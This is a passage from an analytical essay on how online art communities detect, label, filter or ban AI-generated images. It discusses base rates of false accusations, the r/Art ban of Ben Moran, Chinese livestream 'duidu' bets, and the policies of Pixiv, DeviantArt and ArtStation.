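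Familiarity with a style doesn't prevent mistakes either. *AniPrO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked five anime enthusiasts to sort 1,500 images. They caught 83% of the fully generated images, but only 48% of the drawings in which a model had redrawn one part. They also judged 38% of the untouched human drawings to be AI.

Professional artists seem to be better than non-artists at telling human art from AI-generated art. *Organic or Diffused* (2024) reports a study of 3,993 people, including artists, who each judged 20 images. According to the summary in *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2024), crowdworkers who weren't artists generally couldn't tell the two apart, and experts combined with software did best. But experts also show a "skepticism bias", a tendency to label unusual or abstract human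 art as AI-generated, according to the research review in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (Thakur, Li and Stamp, 2026).

Some results are more encouraging. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025), people in a study led by Matthew Groh judged five in six images correctly and improved the more they looked. The underlying paper, *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), adds that participants at first called 63% of images fake, although this bias shrank after a few images. They knew they were looking for fakes, as does a moderator reviewing reported posts. Scores also depend on which images researchers choose. Roca and colleagues point out that they could easily have picked images that fool most people, and they expect people to do worse as generators improve.

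### How well software can tell

Detection programs can be much more accurate than people, at least on familiar material. Roca and colleagues report that their own lab's detector is right more than 95% of the time on both real and generated images.

Thakur and colleagues tested how well AI-image detectors work on a generator they weren't trained on. They trained five detectors on human paintings and on images from two older generators, then tried them on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which is itself about two years old. The best detector was 99.7% accurate on the generators it was trained on but caught only 57% of the images from the newer one. The other four caught between 42% and 56%. Realist pictures were the hardest to detect, and the detectors missed about two thirds of them on average. Someone without special skill may therefore be able to evade a detector just by using a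 more recent model.

The detectors rarely flagged human paintings as AI-generated, with error rates ranging from 0.2% to 8.2%. But those paintings came from styles such as Baroque, Impressionism and Japanese woodblock prints, and the rates may be higher for today's illustrators. When Liu and colleagues used one AI model to classify anime pictures with the help of other models' written descriptions, it wrongly flagged between 42% and 65% of the human drawings, depending on which model wrote the descriptions. They suspect that deliberate choices, such as flat colour and distorted perspective, were misclassified as AI errors. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was given only the images and wrongly flagged just 1.4% of human drawings, but it missed 82% of the partly redrawn ones.

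A gallery's moderators need to know how often a detection program flags human work in the styles their members draw, and how often it catches images from current generators. A vendor's advertised accuracy is not much use to them without those two rates.

### Why most of the accused can be innocent

Suppose a gallery receives 1,000 submissions, of which 100 are generated. Its moderators judge by eye and are right 62% of the time about both kinds of picture. They flag 62 of the generated pictures and 342 (38%) of the 900 human-made ones. About 85% of the 404 flagged pictures are therefore human-made, and 38 generated pictures still get through.

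If a community receives 100 generated pictures and 900 human-made ones, a detector that catches 95% of generated pictures and wrongly flags 2% of human ones would flag 95 generated pictures and 18 human works. About 16% of the flagged pictures would be human-made.

In general, if a share *g* of submissions is generated, and a judge flags a share *s* of generated pictures and a share *f* of human ones, then

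probability that a flagged picture is generated = *gs* / (*gs* + (1 − *g*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on *g*. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a gallery where only 5 submissions in 1,000 are AI-generated.

| Judge | Generated works caught, of 100 | Human works flagged, of 900 | Human share of flagged works | Same, if 5 in 1,000 are generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
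| People, right 62% of the time | 62 | 342 | 85% | 99% |
| People, right five times in six | 83 | 150 | 64% | 98% |
| Detector that catches 95% and wrongly flags 2% | 95 | 18 | 16% | 81% |
| Thakur and colleagues' best detector, on the newer generator | 57 | 2 | 3% | 40% |

The detector in the bottom row wrongly flags very few artists, but it misses 43 of the 100 generated pictures. A community can usually reduce false accusations by accepting more misses, since most detectors give a score and the moderators choose the cutoff.

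Moderators usually check a picture because someone reported it, and reported pictures are probably more likely than others to be generated. Agreement between members can also be strong evidence. If eight people who are each right 62% of the time independently flag the same picture, the chance that it is generated rises from 10% to about 85%. But the eight have to reach that view separately and for different reasons, so eight flags based on the same glossy lighting count as one observation.

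### Accusations on Reddit

Matatov and colleagues searched 57 art forums on Reddit for posts whose author admitted using AI and posts where a commenter alleged it. In 2022 and 2023, the two groups together made up 0.49% of posts with images. Across the full dataset, which runs to the end of 2023, authors admitted AI use in 5,998 posts and commenters alleged it in 4,375; 576 posts were in both groups.

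The true share of generated posts could be higher or lower than 0.49%, because some people hid their AI use successfully and some of the accused were innocent. The counts are also approximate because a language model sorted the comments, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels on 84% of a sample of comments by other users. But if the true share was near 0.5%, the last column of the table applies, and commenters who judged by eye were almost always wrong when they accused someone of using AI.

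Admissions of AI use peaked in August 2022 and then declined. Accusations rose sharply around that month and stayed high for longer. Matatov and colleagues think posters may have become more reluctant to admit AI use as norms turned against it, which would justify some of the continuing suspicion. The share of accusations with a negative tone also rose between the first and last three months of 2023, from 39% to 42% in forums that banned AI and from 28% to 51% in forums with no rule about it.

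Posts that attracted suspicion also tended to be popular. This may be partly because popular posts have more viewers who might accuse the artist. Suppose one viewer in 5,000 makes an accusation, regardless of who made the picture. A drawing with 100 viewers then has a 2% chance of attracting an accusation, while one with 10,000 viewers has an 86% chance. An artist whose work finds a large audience can therefore expect an accusation even if nothing about the picture is suspicious.

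These figures are three years old, and sites vary widely. On Pixiv in spring 2023, about a third of submissions were AI-generated. If a gallery had the same share but nobody labeled the generated images, 55% of the pictures that moderators flagged by eye would still be human work.

### How sure a community should be

A community can't avoid mistakes entirely, so it has to decide which kind it minds more. Let *p* be the probability that a suspected work is generated, *Cx* the cost of excluding a human work, and *Ca* the cost of admitting a generated one. Excluding the work does harm only if a person made it, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*Cx*. Admitting it does harm only if it is generated, so the expected cost is *pCa*. Exclusion is the better choice when (1 − *p*)*Cx* is less than *pCa*, or

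*p* > *Cx* / (*Cx* + *Ca*)

If excluding a human-made work is as bad as admitting a generated one, exclusion is justified when the work is more than 50% likely to be generated. The threshold rises to 80% if excluding a human-made work is four times as bad.

If 100 of 1,000 submissions are generated, a moderator's impression gives only a 15% probability that a work is generated, well below the 80% threshold. A flag from the detector that catches 95% of generated works and wrongly flags 2% of human-made ones gives 84%, just above the threshold. That flag clears 80% only if more than about 8% of submissions are generated. In the gallery with 5 generated works in 1,000, it gives only 19%, so the picture should stay up unless there is other evidence.

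The harm done by a mistake depends on the penalty. An artist may lose some attention if one picture is removed, but a permanent ban can take away an audience they spent years building. If banning an innocent artist is 20 times as bad as leaving one generated picture in the feed, moderators should be more than 95% sure before they impose a ban. The harm also depends on the setting. In a contest with one prize, admitting a generated work may take the prize from someone who earned it, which raises *Ca* and lowers the threshold. Thakur and colleagues make a similar point about software. A newsroom screening for fraud may accept more false alarms to catch more fakes, while anyone ruling on who made an artwork may need a very low false-alarm rate.

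Moderators can also ask for more evidence before they decide. Sending a layer file privately takes most digital artists a few minutes, so even a fairly weak suspicion can justify asking for one. In the best-known false accusation, the moderators turned down this kind of evidence.

### Ben Moran and r/Art

In December 2022, moderators of r/Art, Reddit's largest art forum, which had 22 million members, removed a digital painting called *A Muse in Warzone* and permanently banned the artist who posted it, Minh Anh Nguyen Hoang, who works as Ben Moran. PC Gamer's *Artist banned from art subreddit because their work looked AI-generated* reports that the moderators said Moran had broken the forum's rule against "memes, AI, filters, or other low quality work".

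Moran belonged to a studio of digital artists in Vietnam, and the picture was a commission. A colleague had started it, and Moran told Vice, in *I Don't Believe You*, that they then spent about 100 hours over a month completing it. Moran offered to show the moderators the process or the layered Photoshop file. A moderator replied "I don't believe you" and said that even if Moran had painted it, "it's so obviously an AI-prompted design that it doesn't matter". The moderator advised Moran to find a different style, saying that nobody would believe them and that AI could do better in seconds.

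Moran's account is convincing. They had a public portfolio, offered the file before the dispute became famous, and later posted their references, which Artnet News reproduced. Nobody seems to have produced evidence of AI use beyond the look of the picture.

By saying it "doesn't matter" whether Moran painted the picture, the moderator also changed the rule from a ban on AI to a ban on a style. Vice described that style as painterly, with women in warrior-like outfits, and noted that it existed long before image generators. Models produce a lot of it partly because artists had already posted so much of it online. Artists whose style the models learned best are therefore especially likely to be accused, even though a ban is supposed to protect artists like them.

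Moran told Hyperallergic that the moderators never contacted them again. Other artists reposted the painting in solidarity, and the moderators closed the forum to outsiders for most of a day, blaming an organised harassment campaign. One moderator told Vice that moderators are unpaid volunteers who sometimes have bad days, but that reversing the ban would let "online trolls" dictate the state of the community. Harassing volunteers is wrong, but it has no bearing on who painted the picture. The public row made the decision a test of the moderators' authority, which probably made it harder for them to correct a mistake.

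### Drawing live to settle a bet

The Chinese commission community that Shen and colleagues studied has gone much further in demanding proof. Members there settle some disputes through an "AI duidu", a bet in which the accused artist has to draw in front of a live audience. The 17 people interviewed had taken part as accusers, accused artists or intermediaries. A duidu usually has four stages:

1. A member accuses an artist of using AI, and the argument escalates until one side proposes a duidu. Accused artists propose it surprisingly often.
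2. The two sides agree on terms and choose an intermediary to hold the stakes. Each side commonly puts up two to three times the artist's commission price.
3. The artist draws on a livestream. The accuser often sets the subject and reveals it only after the stream starts, so that the artist can't prepare a generated image. Two hours is normal, though some streams have lasted all night.
4. Recognised artists and experienced buyers compare the new drawing with the disputed picture and vote on whether the artist used AI for the disputed one. The intermediary pays the winner.

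The first duidus involved no money. One intermediary recalled that the community added stakes to discourage artists from disappearing and to compensate those who turned out to be innocent.

Compensation seems rare, because accusers usually win. In one vote, 157 of 202 voters (78%) decided the artist had used AI. In another, where each side had staked 800 yuan, 252 of 287 (88%) did. One accuser guessed that artists had cleared their names "maybe ten or twenty" times in total. No artist had won in any of the interviewees' own cases, although several cases had collapsed before a vote and a few were still in progress.

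Another interviewee said the results are lopsided because members are less likely to challenge an artist whose work has no visible problems. That is plausible, but voters who are too quick to convict would produce the same pattern, and nobody knows enough about how the disputed pictures were made to tell which explanation is right. A 78% vote also doesn't mean a 78% chance that the artist used AI, because the votes aren't independent. The voters have usually watched the same stream or looked at the same screenshots, and in some cases a prominent artist's opinion settled the matter.

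The process also goes wrong for reasons unrelated to drawing. One accused artist thought that finishing a handmade picture on the stream was enough to win, and learned only after losing that it was not. Some people changed the rules the day before the stream or during it. One intermediary ran off with the money. Artists who lose can be blacklisted or lose their certification on commission platforms, and members may treat a refusal to take part as a confession. One accused artist, whose duidu never reached a verdict, said, "People announce who won, but few ever speak of the psychological problems." She reported online harassment to the police, who opened a case for insult.

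### Why the test can't settle a skilled artist's case

A duidu tests whether someone can draw a picture like the disputed one. Failing is strong evidence against a person who can't draw at all, because making the picture by hand would have required that skill. One accuser thought ten minutes of sketching was enough in obvious cases.

Suppose voters initially think there is a 50% chance that the suspect used AI. Suppose also that 80% of artists who drew such a picture themselves can match it on a stream, and the rest fail because of nerves. Only 5% of unskilled people who used a generator can match it. A suspect who fails is then about 83% likely to have used AI, and one who passes is about 6% likely to have used it.

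If the suspect is a skilled illustrator who may have generated this particular picture to save time, they have the same 80% chance of passing whether they did or not. The probability that they used AI therefore stays at 50% after the stream, whether they pass or fail. An intermediary described a famous case much like this, in which the artist's past work matched the disputed picture but many people still believed he had used AI to retouch it.

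Cheating further weakens the test, since a suspect can hire a stand-in or keep a reference image out of the camera's view. Most interviewees still thought duidus were worthwhile as a deterrent, and one called them "a filter". They can discourage people with no drawing skill from selling generated work as their own, but they don't resolve the hardest accusations.

### Who bears the burden of proof

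Artists elsewhere also go to some lengths to prove their innocence. Shen and colleagues mention people on TikTok and Reddit who post time-lapse videos of themselves recreating a picture or making a new one. Such evidence is convincing only while it is much harder to fake than to produce. Even when most artists can produce it easily, some find it much harder.

Artists' evidence may count against them if their methods are unusual. One accuser distrusted a video because it began with line work and showed no draft. Another interviewee was suspicious of layer files in which a finished detail appeared with no rough painting beneath it. Some artists do work that way. Artists who change style face a similar problem, because their first picture in the new style has no earlier work to match.

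Artists who work slowly can't fit their process into a livestream. Moran's painting took about 100 hours, so a two-hour test would have covered 2% of it. Shen and colleagues point out that the format favours people who work continuously over those who need to reflect at length, make several attempts or take breaks. One duidu limited bathroom breaks to five minutes. Another accused artist streamed for four hours after a full day's work, lost concentration when viewers mocked the early stages, and was unhappy with the result. Artists on a stream also avoid ordinary corrections because redrawing a line might look suspicious.

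Artists who can't stream may have no way to answer an accusation. One accuser acknowledged that refusing to stream can't be decisive, since "there are plenty of socially anxious artists". Others may not own a second camera, or may share a room with people who don't want to appear online. One accused artist refused to show their hands and surroundings because they found the demand degrading.

**Disabled artists** can face all these difficulties, and the cues people use to spot AI images may also make them more likely to be accused. Shen's interviewees looked for warped eyelashes, mismatched ears and contradictory lighting, which a person with low vision or a tremor may draw by hand. In *Protect Disabled Artists From False AI Accusations*, a petition from April 2026, a blind artist who gives their name as K W describes a client who sent screenshots of "errors" in a commission as proof of AI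 use. K W writes that the errors came from their blindness, but that the client wouldn't listen and ended the commission. K W returned the money, and says that other accusations led to bans from several platforms. They became afraid to share their art and withdrew from art communities.

This is one person's account, and the client might tell it differently. Nobody has measured how often disabled artists face false accusations. But the mechanism is plausible, given that Liu and colleagues found AI models misreading stylised drawings and that experts tend to suspect unusual human work.

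In cases like these, false accusations amount to a second form of exclusion. The usual exclusion argument is about people who need AI to take part, and a community can answer that it has chosen to value drawing. That answer doesn't apply to K W or Moran, who did the drawing. Formal bans also undercount the people excluded, since some of the accused leave on their own and others never post the picture that might attract suspicion.

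A community can reduce the harm from false accusations without giving up its rule. It can investigate privately, let artists choose what evidence to offer, and leave a picture up when the evidence is inconclusive. It can also announce publicly when it has cleared someone, which the Chinese community rarely did in a way that restored an artist's reputation. These steps take volunteers' time, and a more lenient standard will let some liars through.

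If a community replaced its ban on AI-generated art with a labelling rule, honest AI users would have less reason to hide their use of AI, but moderators would still have to decide whether an unlabelled picture was generated and could still accuse the wrong person.

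## Admitting generated work under labels, filters and separate sections

DeviantArt decided early not to ban generated work. Gizmodo's *DeviantArt Has a Plan to Keep Its Users' Art Somewhat Safe* (2022) quotes its chief marketing officer, Liat Gurwicz, who called a ban "a temporary Band-Aid". Gurwicz argued that a ban would require the site to judge cases such as a hand-drawn figure in front of a generated background.

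Under a labelling rule, somebody still has to decide whether a drawing needs a label. But wrongly labelling a drawing does the artist less harm than wrongly removing it, because the drawing may lose some viewers but not all of them.

Communities that admit generated work use several devices, which protect different people:

| Device | What it changes | Whose cost it should reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Upload label | Viewers learn how the uploader says the picture was made | Viewers and buyers, who would otherwise have to guess |
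| Viewer filter | Labelled work disappears from that viewer's pages | Viewers who don't want to see it |
| Separate rankings | Generated pictures compete for places only with each other | Artists who would lose a place to a generated picture |
| Removal from search | Searching and browsing no longer turn up labelled work | Other sellers, and buyers who want human-made work |
| Separate contest category | Judges compare generated entries only with each other | Entrants who drew their pictures |
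| Community for generated work only | Generated work has its own audience | People who make it, and members elsewhere who don't want it |

On a gallery site, the filter, the rankings and the removal from search affect only pictures labelled as AI-generated, so someone who leaves the label off avoids all three.

### Pixiv, DeviantArt and Cubebrush

Pixiv introduced its label for AI-generated work on October 31, 2022, four weeks after NovelAI launched its image generator, and added separate rankings on November 1. According to pixiv's *We have released new features addressing AI-generated work* (2022), uploaders should mark a picture as AI-generated if AI carried out "all or most of the production process", so Gurwicz's drawing with a generated background would probably not need the label.

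Pixiv also gave viewers a filter but showed generated work by default, so members who never opened their settings kept seeing it. Those who did could choose only to "Display fewer" such pictures, which might not hide them all.

In May 2023, pixiv added its labelling requirement for AI-generated work to its guidelines. The site also reserved the right to add the label itself where it can objectively judge that AI made a work, and prohibited members from posting in high volumes to monopolize space (pixiv, 2023). The volume limit applies regardless of the tool used, so moderators can enforce it without working out how a picture was made.

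DeviantArt had more generated work from the start. Artnet News reported in 2022 that submissions of AI images had risen 1,000% in four months. The site automatically tagged pictures from its own generator, DreamUp, and planned to let members control how much AI work appeared in their feeds. In June 2023 it announced that members would have to disclose the use of any AI tool, according to RightsTech's *DeviantArt's Decision to Label AI Images Sparks Vicious Debate Among Artists* (2023).

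Both policies still appear in *Platform AI Policies*, a 2026 comparison of art sites. *Platform AI Policies* also reports that DeviantArt applies the label itself when a file's metadata (information stored alongside the picture, such as the name of the program that made it) indicates AI. DeviantArt's chief executive, Moti Levy, told Tubefilter in 2026 that the company had been "100% right" to admit generated work, and that the lines between AI users and traditional digital artists were starting to blur. If he is right about the blurring, a label with only two settings will become less informative each year.

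Cubebrush, a marketplace for artists' digital products, has a much harsher rule, which *Platform AI Policies* dates to May 2025. Sellers must label AI content, and the site then hides it from search and storefronts, which makes it "essentially invisible". This is close to a ban in practice, because sellers who follow the rule lose almost all the customers who would have found their work by browsing, and those customers are the main reason to join a marketplace. Sellers can presumably still send people a direct link.

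Labels are less useful when buyers can't filter by them. Unity, which makes software for building games, requires publishers in its asset store to disclose AI use and what they used it for. According to a reply in *Is there an option to filter out AI assets*, the disclosure is at the bottom of the product page, and the store had no way to hide such products. Buyers who read that far won't be misled, but they have to open every product's page to check for AI use. One customer in the thread had lost interest in buying anything from the store while it allowed AI content.

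Filters become harder to design as AI use spreads. On the games store Steam, 49.9% of new releases in October 2026 disclosed generative AI, up from 1.7% in January 2024 (松本, 2026, *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示*). Art was the most common use, and some customers want a filter. Developers declare their own AI use, so part of the rise may reflect more honesty rather than more AI. But a filter that hid every game disclosing AI would remove about half of new releases, and it would treat a game with one generated texture the same as a game made mostly by a model. Unity's written descriptions give buyers more detail, though software can't filter them as easily.

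The spread of AI has also led communities to reconsider banning AI work outright. RenderHub, a marketplace for 3D models, had always taken a firm stance against AI. Its *Feedback Request*, posted early in 2026, proposed relying on disclosure and letting users choose what they see, because the technology was advancing so quickly.

### Separate sections for commissions

Pixiv also tried to separate the two kinds of work on Requests, its commission service, where artists could offer either traditional or AI-generated pictures under clearly distinct terms. From May 29, 2023, it barred everyone from accepting requests for generated work. pixiv (2023) explained that some people were using AI alone to fill requests far faster than before, and that clients had begun sending the same request to several AI users, then cancelling the rest as soon as one accepted. Pixiv expected more of this trading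 "without regard to the creators".

Pixiv had set up Requests to connect fans with artists, but clients who ordered from whoever answered first weren't interested in that connection. They knew they were ordering AI work, so the complaint wasn't about deception. Pixiv gave no figures, so it's hard to say how common this was, but its account fits what Shen and colleagues heard from buyers who valued talking with the artist.

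Crepe, another commission platform, leaves part of the decision to the client. Crepe's *Notice Regarding Amendments to Service Terms and Conditions* bars artists from using generative AI unless they give notice beforehand, get the client's consent and disclose the use. If an artist breaks the rule, Crepe may treat the commission as unsuitable for sale. Requiring consent suits commissions better than a gallery label does, because a single client is paying and can say what they object to. The requirement also stops artists from treating a client's silence as permission, as some of the freelancers interviewed by Hwang and colleagues did.

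Platforms may also promise a separate section and not deliver it. The Chinese site Lofter opened an image generator on March 6, 2023, and withdrew it two days later after creators protested. It then promised measures including a separate section for generated work. *Platform AI Policies* reports that a search covering the following year found no public sign of the section.

### A real photograph in an AI category

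A contest can give generated work its own category, so that people who draw don't lose prizes to it. But a separate category still depends on entrants telling the truth, and in 2024 one entrant passed off human-made work as generated. San Diego Comic-Con's art show once tried a different compromise. It allowed generated works but barred their sale, which was supposed to discourage people from submitting them, according to 404 Media's *Comic-Con Bans AI Art After Artist Pushback*.

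The photographer Miles Astray entered a real photograph in the AI category of the 1839 Awards, a colour-photography contest. It showed a flamingo scratching its belly, with its neck bent so that it looked headless. The jury gave it third place and it won the public vote. When Astray revealed he had taken it with a camera, the organisers disqualified it. He said he wanted to show that human-made work hadn't lost its relevance.

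The organisers were right to disqualify Astray's photograph from the category for generated work, even though many people would call a photograph more authentic than a generated picture. The judges had credited him with getting a strange and convincing image out of a model, which he had not done, and the other entrants had relied on competing only with generated work. One picture is weak evidence that nature can still outdo the machine, especially as Astray chose one that looked impossible. It is better evidence that judges can't tell by eye whether a photograph has been entered as generated work, or generated work as a photograph.

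### Reddit forums for generated work only

Each Reddit forum (a "subreddit") sets its own rules on generated work. Some art forums, such as r/Art, ban it. Others can admit it under a tag or have no rule on it, and some, such as r/aiArt, are dedicated to it. In the data from Matatov and colleagues, the share of AI accusations with a negative tone rose much faster in 2023 in forums with no rule than in forums with a ban.

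In *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) analysed about 113,000 AI-related conversations from 80 creative subreddits between April 2022 and February 2025. The sample included both traditional art and AI-art forums. Members mostly discussed how to use the tools well, and talk of ethics surged only around major news. Some members posted complete prompts as examples, while others shared prompts that weren't working and asked for help.

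This kind of teaching could make prompting a practice in MacIntyre's sense. The study found conversations by searching for AI terms and included forums devoted to particular tools, so unsurprisingly people talked about tools. Still, a post asking how to fix a prompt gets useful answers in an AI forum, while it would probably annoy people in a drawing forum.

Members of a forum for generated work can post it without having to defend it, and moderators rarely need to ask whether AI was involved. But someone who uses a generator to illustrate a fantasy world may want to show the pictures to people who love fantasy art, and many of them don't visit that forum.

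### ArtStation

A gallery that makes labels optional can face protests, as ArtStation did in December 2022, when thousands of its users joined a protest against AI-generated images that filled its front page. 80 Level's *ArtStation's Artists Have United in Protest Against AI-Generated Images* quotes Jon Neimeister, who led 2D art for the game *SMITE*. He warned that if generated images flooded the site, which mainly hosts professional portfolios, art directors would stop looking for talent there. He thought it was no place for AI art, "at least not without a proper tagging and filtering system". Another artist in the article thought tags and filters weren't enough and wanted a ban.

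ArtStation answered the next day that its guidelines didn't prohibit AI and that it didn't plan to ban it, according to 80 Level's *ArtStation Responds to the "No to AI-Generated Images" Protest*. It then introduced a "NoAI" tag, which artists could add to their work to forbid its use in training. ArtStation's *NoAI Tagging on Projects* (2022) explained that the tag was off by default because the site didn't want to become a "gatekeeper" that stifled AI research. The tag addressed the complaint about consent only for artists who turned it on, and it didn't affect the generated pictures on the front page.

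ArtStation also began removing the protest images. *ArtStation is hiding anti-AI artwork images on its platform* (Carter, 2022) reported that the site cited its terms of service, but that it was unclear which term the images broke, other than possibly the one against spam and bulk messages. Spam would have been a defensible reason, since thousands of copies of one graphic bury other people's work. But the protesters were making much the same complaint about generated images, which ArtStation left up.

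By February 2023, ArtStation members could hide AI work on the homepage and in search results. The filter removed anything tagged "CreatedWithAI" or listed as made with generative software. But *AI Filters* (2023) only encouraged artists to disclose their use of AI. An artist could avoid the filter by leaving off the tag, apparently without breaking any rule.

This arrangement lasted more than three years. In August 2026 Epic Games sold ArtStation to KitBash, a company that runs platforms for 3D art. A few weeks later, according to 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work*, KitBash turned NoAI on by default for new and existing work and started working with the internet company Cloudflare to block programs that collect images for AI training. It also admitted that the CreatedWithAI label and the filters had not done enough to stop generated images from overwhelming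 the site's search and recommendations. It promised better tools but didn't say what they would be or when they would arrive.

ArtStation's Marketplace still allows generated work, but sellers must label products that contain it. ArtStation (2026) has announced that the Marketplace, for which the labeling rule was written, will stop taking orders on December 18, 2026, and that digital products will move to another company, Gumroad.

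Plunkett (2026), in *ArtStation Has New Owners*, found that most professional artists' reactions fell between "finally" and "fine, but it's too late", since AI companies had already had years to copy the site's pictures. Foley (2026) noted in *ArtStation is taking action against AI art* that others thought there was an easier solution. The obvious one is a ban, which 80 Level also expected some artists to keep demanding.

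A new owner has reasons to criticise the old one's policy, but it also has good reasons not to announce that its own filters don't work. I take the admission as fairly strong evidence that voluntary labels aren't enough for a large gallery. It isn't much evidence about compulsory labels, which ArtStation never tried for portfolios.

### Why a label makes hiding AI use more rewarding

The better a filter protects people who draw, the more someone with a generated picture gains by leaving the label off. Suppose a picture could reach 10,000 viewers, and one in ten changes the site's default setting. With an honest label, the picture would lose 1,000 viewers if the site shows generated work by default, and 9,000 if the site hides it by default.

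Labelling generated work leads viewers to treat a missing label as a sign that a person made the picture, which makes unlabelled work more attractive.

Du, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Cat-and-Mouse in the Gallery*, studied an online art platform that first made disclosure of AI use compulsory, then began detecting it from metadata and adding labels automatically. They looked for sudden changes in behaviour around the date of each change. Compulsory disclosure at first reduced label evasion, but evasion rose again after automatic detection arrived, as people adapted to what the software checked. Unlabelled works received more engagement and sales than labelled ones.

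Stronger enforcement led to more cheating partly because metadata is easy to remove, for example by uploading a screenshot of the picture. Du and colleagues argue that the new system also reduced ambiguity about how the site catches offenders. People who know that it reads the metadata can remove the metadata and no longer have to worry about every upload.

Detection can raise the reward for evading it, as the valuations from the lemons example show (100 for a drawing and 20 for a generated picture). If a site has 70 drawings and 30 generated pictures, all unlabelled, the average picture is worth 76, so hiding AI use gains a seller 56. If software catches 20 of the generated pictures, only 10 of the remaining 80 pictures are generated. The average rises to 90, and evading detection now gains a seller 70. If the 20 sellers who were caught then learn to strip their metadata, the average falls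 back to 76, though buyers who don't notice may keep paying 90.

Something else may have changed on the platform around the same dates, such as a better generator arriving, and a comparison over time can't fully separate the two. Any count of evaders also depends on spotting them, so it may miss the most skilful. But the result is what one would expect from a detection rule that everyone understands.

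A site could restore some of the uncertainty by privately asking a random sample of people who post unlabelled work for a sketch or layer file. A random request doesn't accuse anyone, so it does less harm than waiting for members to report each other. It would still burden artists who don't keep such files.

### Certifying human-made work instead

The alternative is to mark the human-made work. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a "Human Authored" mark for books. To use it, authors sign a licence and state that a person wrote the text, apart from minor help such as spelling and grammar checks. The Guild can act against misuse of its trademark, but it relies on the author's word that the statement is true.

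According to DriveThruComics' *Managing AI-Generated Content*, publishers can label a title "Handcrafted", label it as containing AI-generated content or leave the question unanswered. "Handcrafted" means that an artist made the artwork without AI-generation programs. A sister marketplace bans generated work but has a workable rule for ordinary software that now includes AI. Photoshop's built-in AI features count as generative there only if the user asked the program to generate part of the image, according to DriveThruComics' *Managing AI-Generated Content and DriveThru Policy*.

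Content Credentials, a technical standard backed by Adobe and other companies, lets a camera or drawing program attach a signed record of how it made or changed a file. Anyone can check whether someone has tampered with the record, but even an intact record can't rule out that the artist traced a generated image displayed on a second screen.

All three schemes require a dishonest person to make a false statement, whereas a label on generated work lets them say nothing. Someone who falsely claims the "Handcrafted" label has clearly broken a commitment and can't plead that they misunderstood the rules. Having to make a false claim may deter people who would leave a box unticked but wouldn't tell an outright lie.

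If a label for human-made work becomes common, viewers will start to suspect work without it, including work by honest artists who choose not to use it. David Revoy, an artist who doesn't use generative AI, declines in *Artificial Inteligence* to tag his pictures #HumanArt, #HumanMade or #NoAI. A buyer who took the missing tag as a sign of AI would be wrong. DriveThruComics' unanswered option is a sensible precaution because it distinguishes not answering from admitting AI use.

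### How far labels answer the three arguments

Labels do little for the craft argument unless they change which work gets attention. In the study by Kim and colleagues, Pixiv had a label and filter in place, and was rolling out separate rankings, for five of the six months covered after NovelAI's launch. Illustrators still received fewer bookmarks and posted less than expected. The losses might have been worse without those measures, though the data can't show by how much. But a filter that most people have to find and switch on was clearly not enough to prevent them. In the stock-image marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied, labels were compulsory and human-made images still lost sales.

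Hiding generated work by default, or removing it from search as Cubebrush does, would protect artists' audience much better. It would also give people the strongest reason to lie, so a community that chooses it needs a way to check unlabelled work.

The row at Belfast Exposed in 2026 shows which objections remain when a gallery openly shows generated work. Johnny Sheridan defended his images by pointing to the work that went into them. May wrote that the gallery's decision had split creative people "down the middle", and thought everyone had a point. People were arguing about a public decision to show AI-generated art, so concealment can't have been the main issue. May's comparison with Refik Anadol, who compiled his own training data, suggests that consent was part of the dispute. Others in Belfast, such as the Christmas market's co-organiser, had already objected to artists who skip the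 hard work, and a more prominent label wouldn't satisfy either group.

Compulsory labels come closest to answering the trust argument, but how well they work depends on enforcement. On the platform that Du and colleagues studied, viewers rewarded unlabelled work more while evasion of the labels was rising, so some of their new confidence in it was probably misplaced.

Labels answer much of the objection that bans exclude people who need a generator, because those people can at least take part, though they may be harassed for it. Creative Commons reports that artists who use AI have faced harassment and even death threats, and published an open letter from more than 70 of them. A label makes such artists easier for harassers to find, so a site that requires one also has to protect the people who comply.

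Nobody is entitled to an audience, so artists have no claim on viewers who filter out AI work. But a site still decides how many other viewers they can reach. On DeviantArt, Sean Aaberg, the illustrator who turned to Midjourney after a stroke, could show his pictures to anyone who hadn't chosen to avoid them. On Cubebrush, he would have a page, but almost nobody could find it. Either site would also give him the same label as someone who typed one sentence and kept the first result, unless it let him add a line about what he did himself.

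## Bans: where communities draw the line and how artists respond

Cubebrush accepts labelled AI-generated work but hides it, while some communities ban generated work altogether. These bans differ in how much AI use they allow, ranging from those that exclude only work made "completely" with AI to those that exclude work if AI was used "at any point".

### What the wording lets through

San Diego Comic-Con's art show bars material that AI created "either partially or wholly". UK Games Expo, Britain's largest tabletop-games convention, is less strict. Its *AI Policy* prohibits products that exhibitors made "completely or in significant part" with AI, but allows tools for spell checking, "minor editing and aiding in production or accessibility", as long as people carry out "the central creative process".

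Bandcamp, a site where musicians sell their recordings, has a similar rule against music "generated wholly or in substantial part by AI", quoted in Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026).

The Nebula Awards, given by the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA), have the strictest wording. Under the rules announced in *AMENDED RULES for the Nebula Awards* (Ristau, 2025), a work is ineligible if a large language model wrote any part of it. Authors who used one "at any point during the writing process" must also disclose this, and SFWA will then disqualify the work.

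Newgrounds still lets artists put a generated background behind a character they drew, if they disclose it. Cara, a social network and portfolio site for artists, keeps generated images out of portfolios but lets members post labeled ones elsewhere on the site for news and discussion.

Three cases show how much these differences matter. One artist draws a dragon and uses AI to generate the mountains behind it. Another generates a dragon, studies its pose, then draws a new one by hand. A third has a tremor and uses AI to redraw shaky lines. The equivalents for Bandcamp are a generated backing track for a human singer, a generated demo that gives a band ideas, and a tool that corrects the timing of a musician with a tremor. For the Nebulas, the equivalents are a generated paragraph of scenery, a plot idea from a chatbot, and a language model that tidies a dyslexic writer's sentences.

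The table gives the plainest reading of each rule, though the organisers could decide otherwise.

| Community | Generated background | Generated reference | Tool used because of a disability |
|---|---|---|---|
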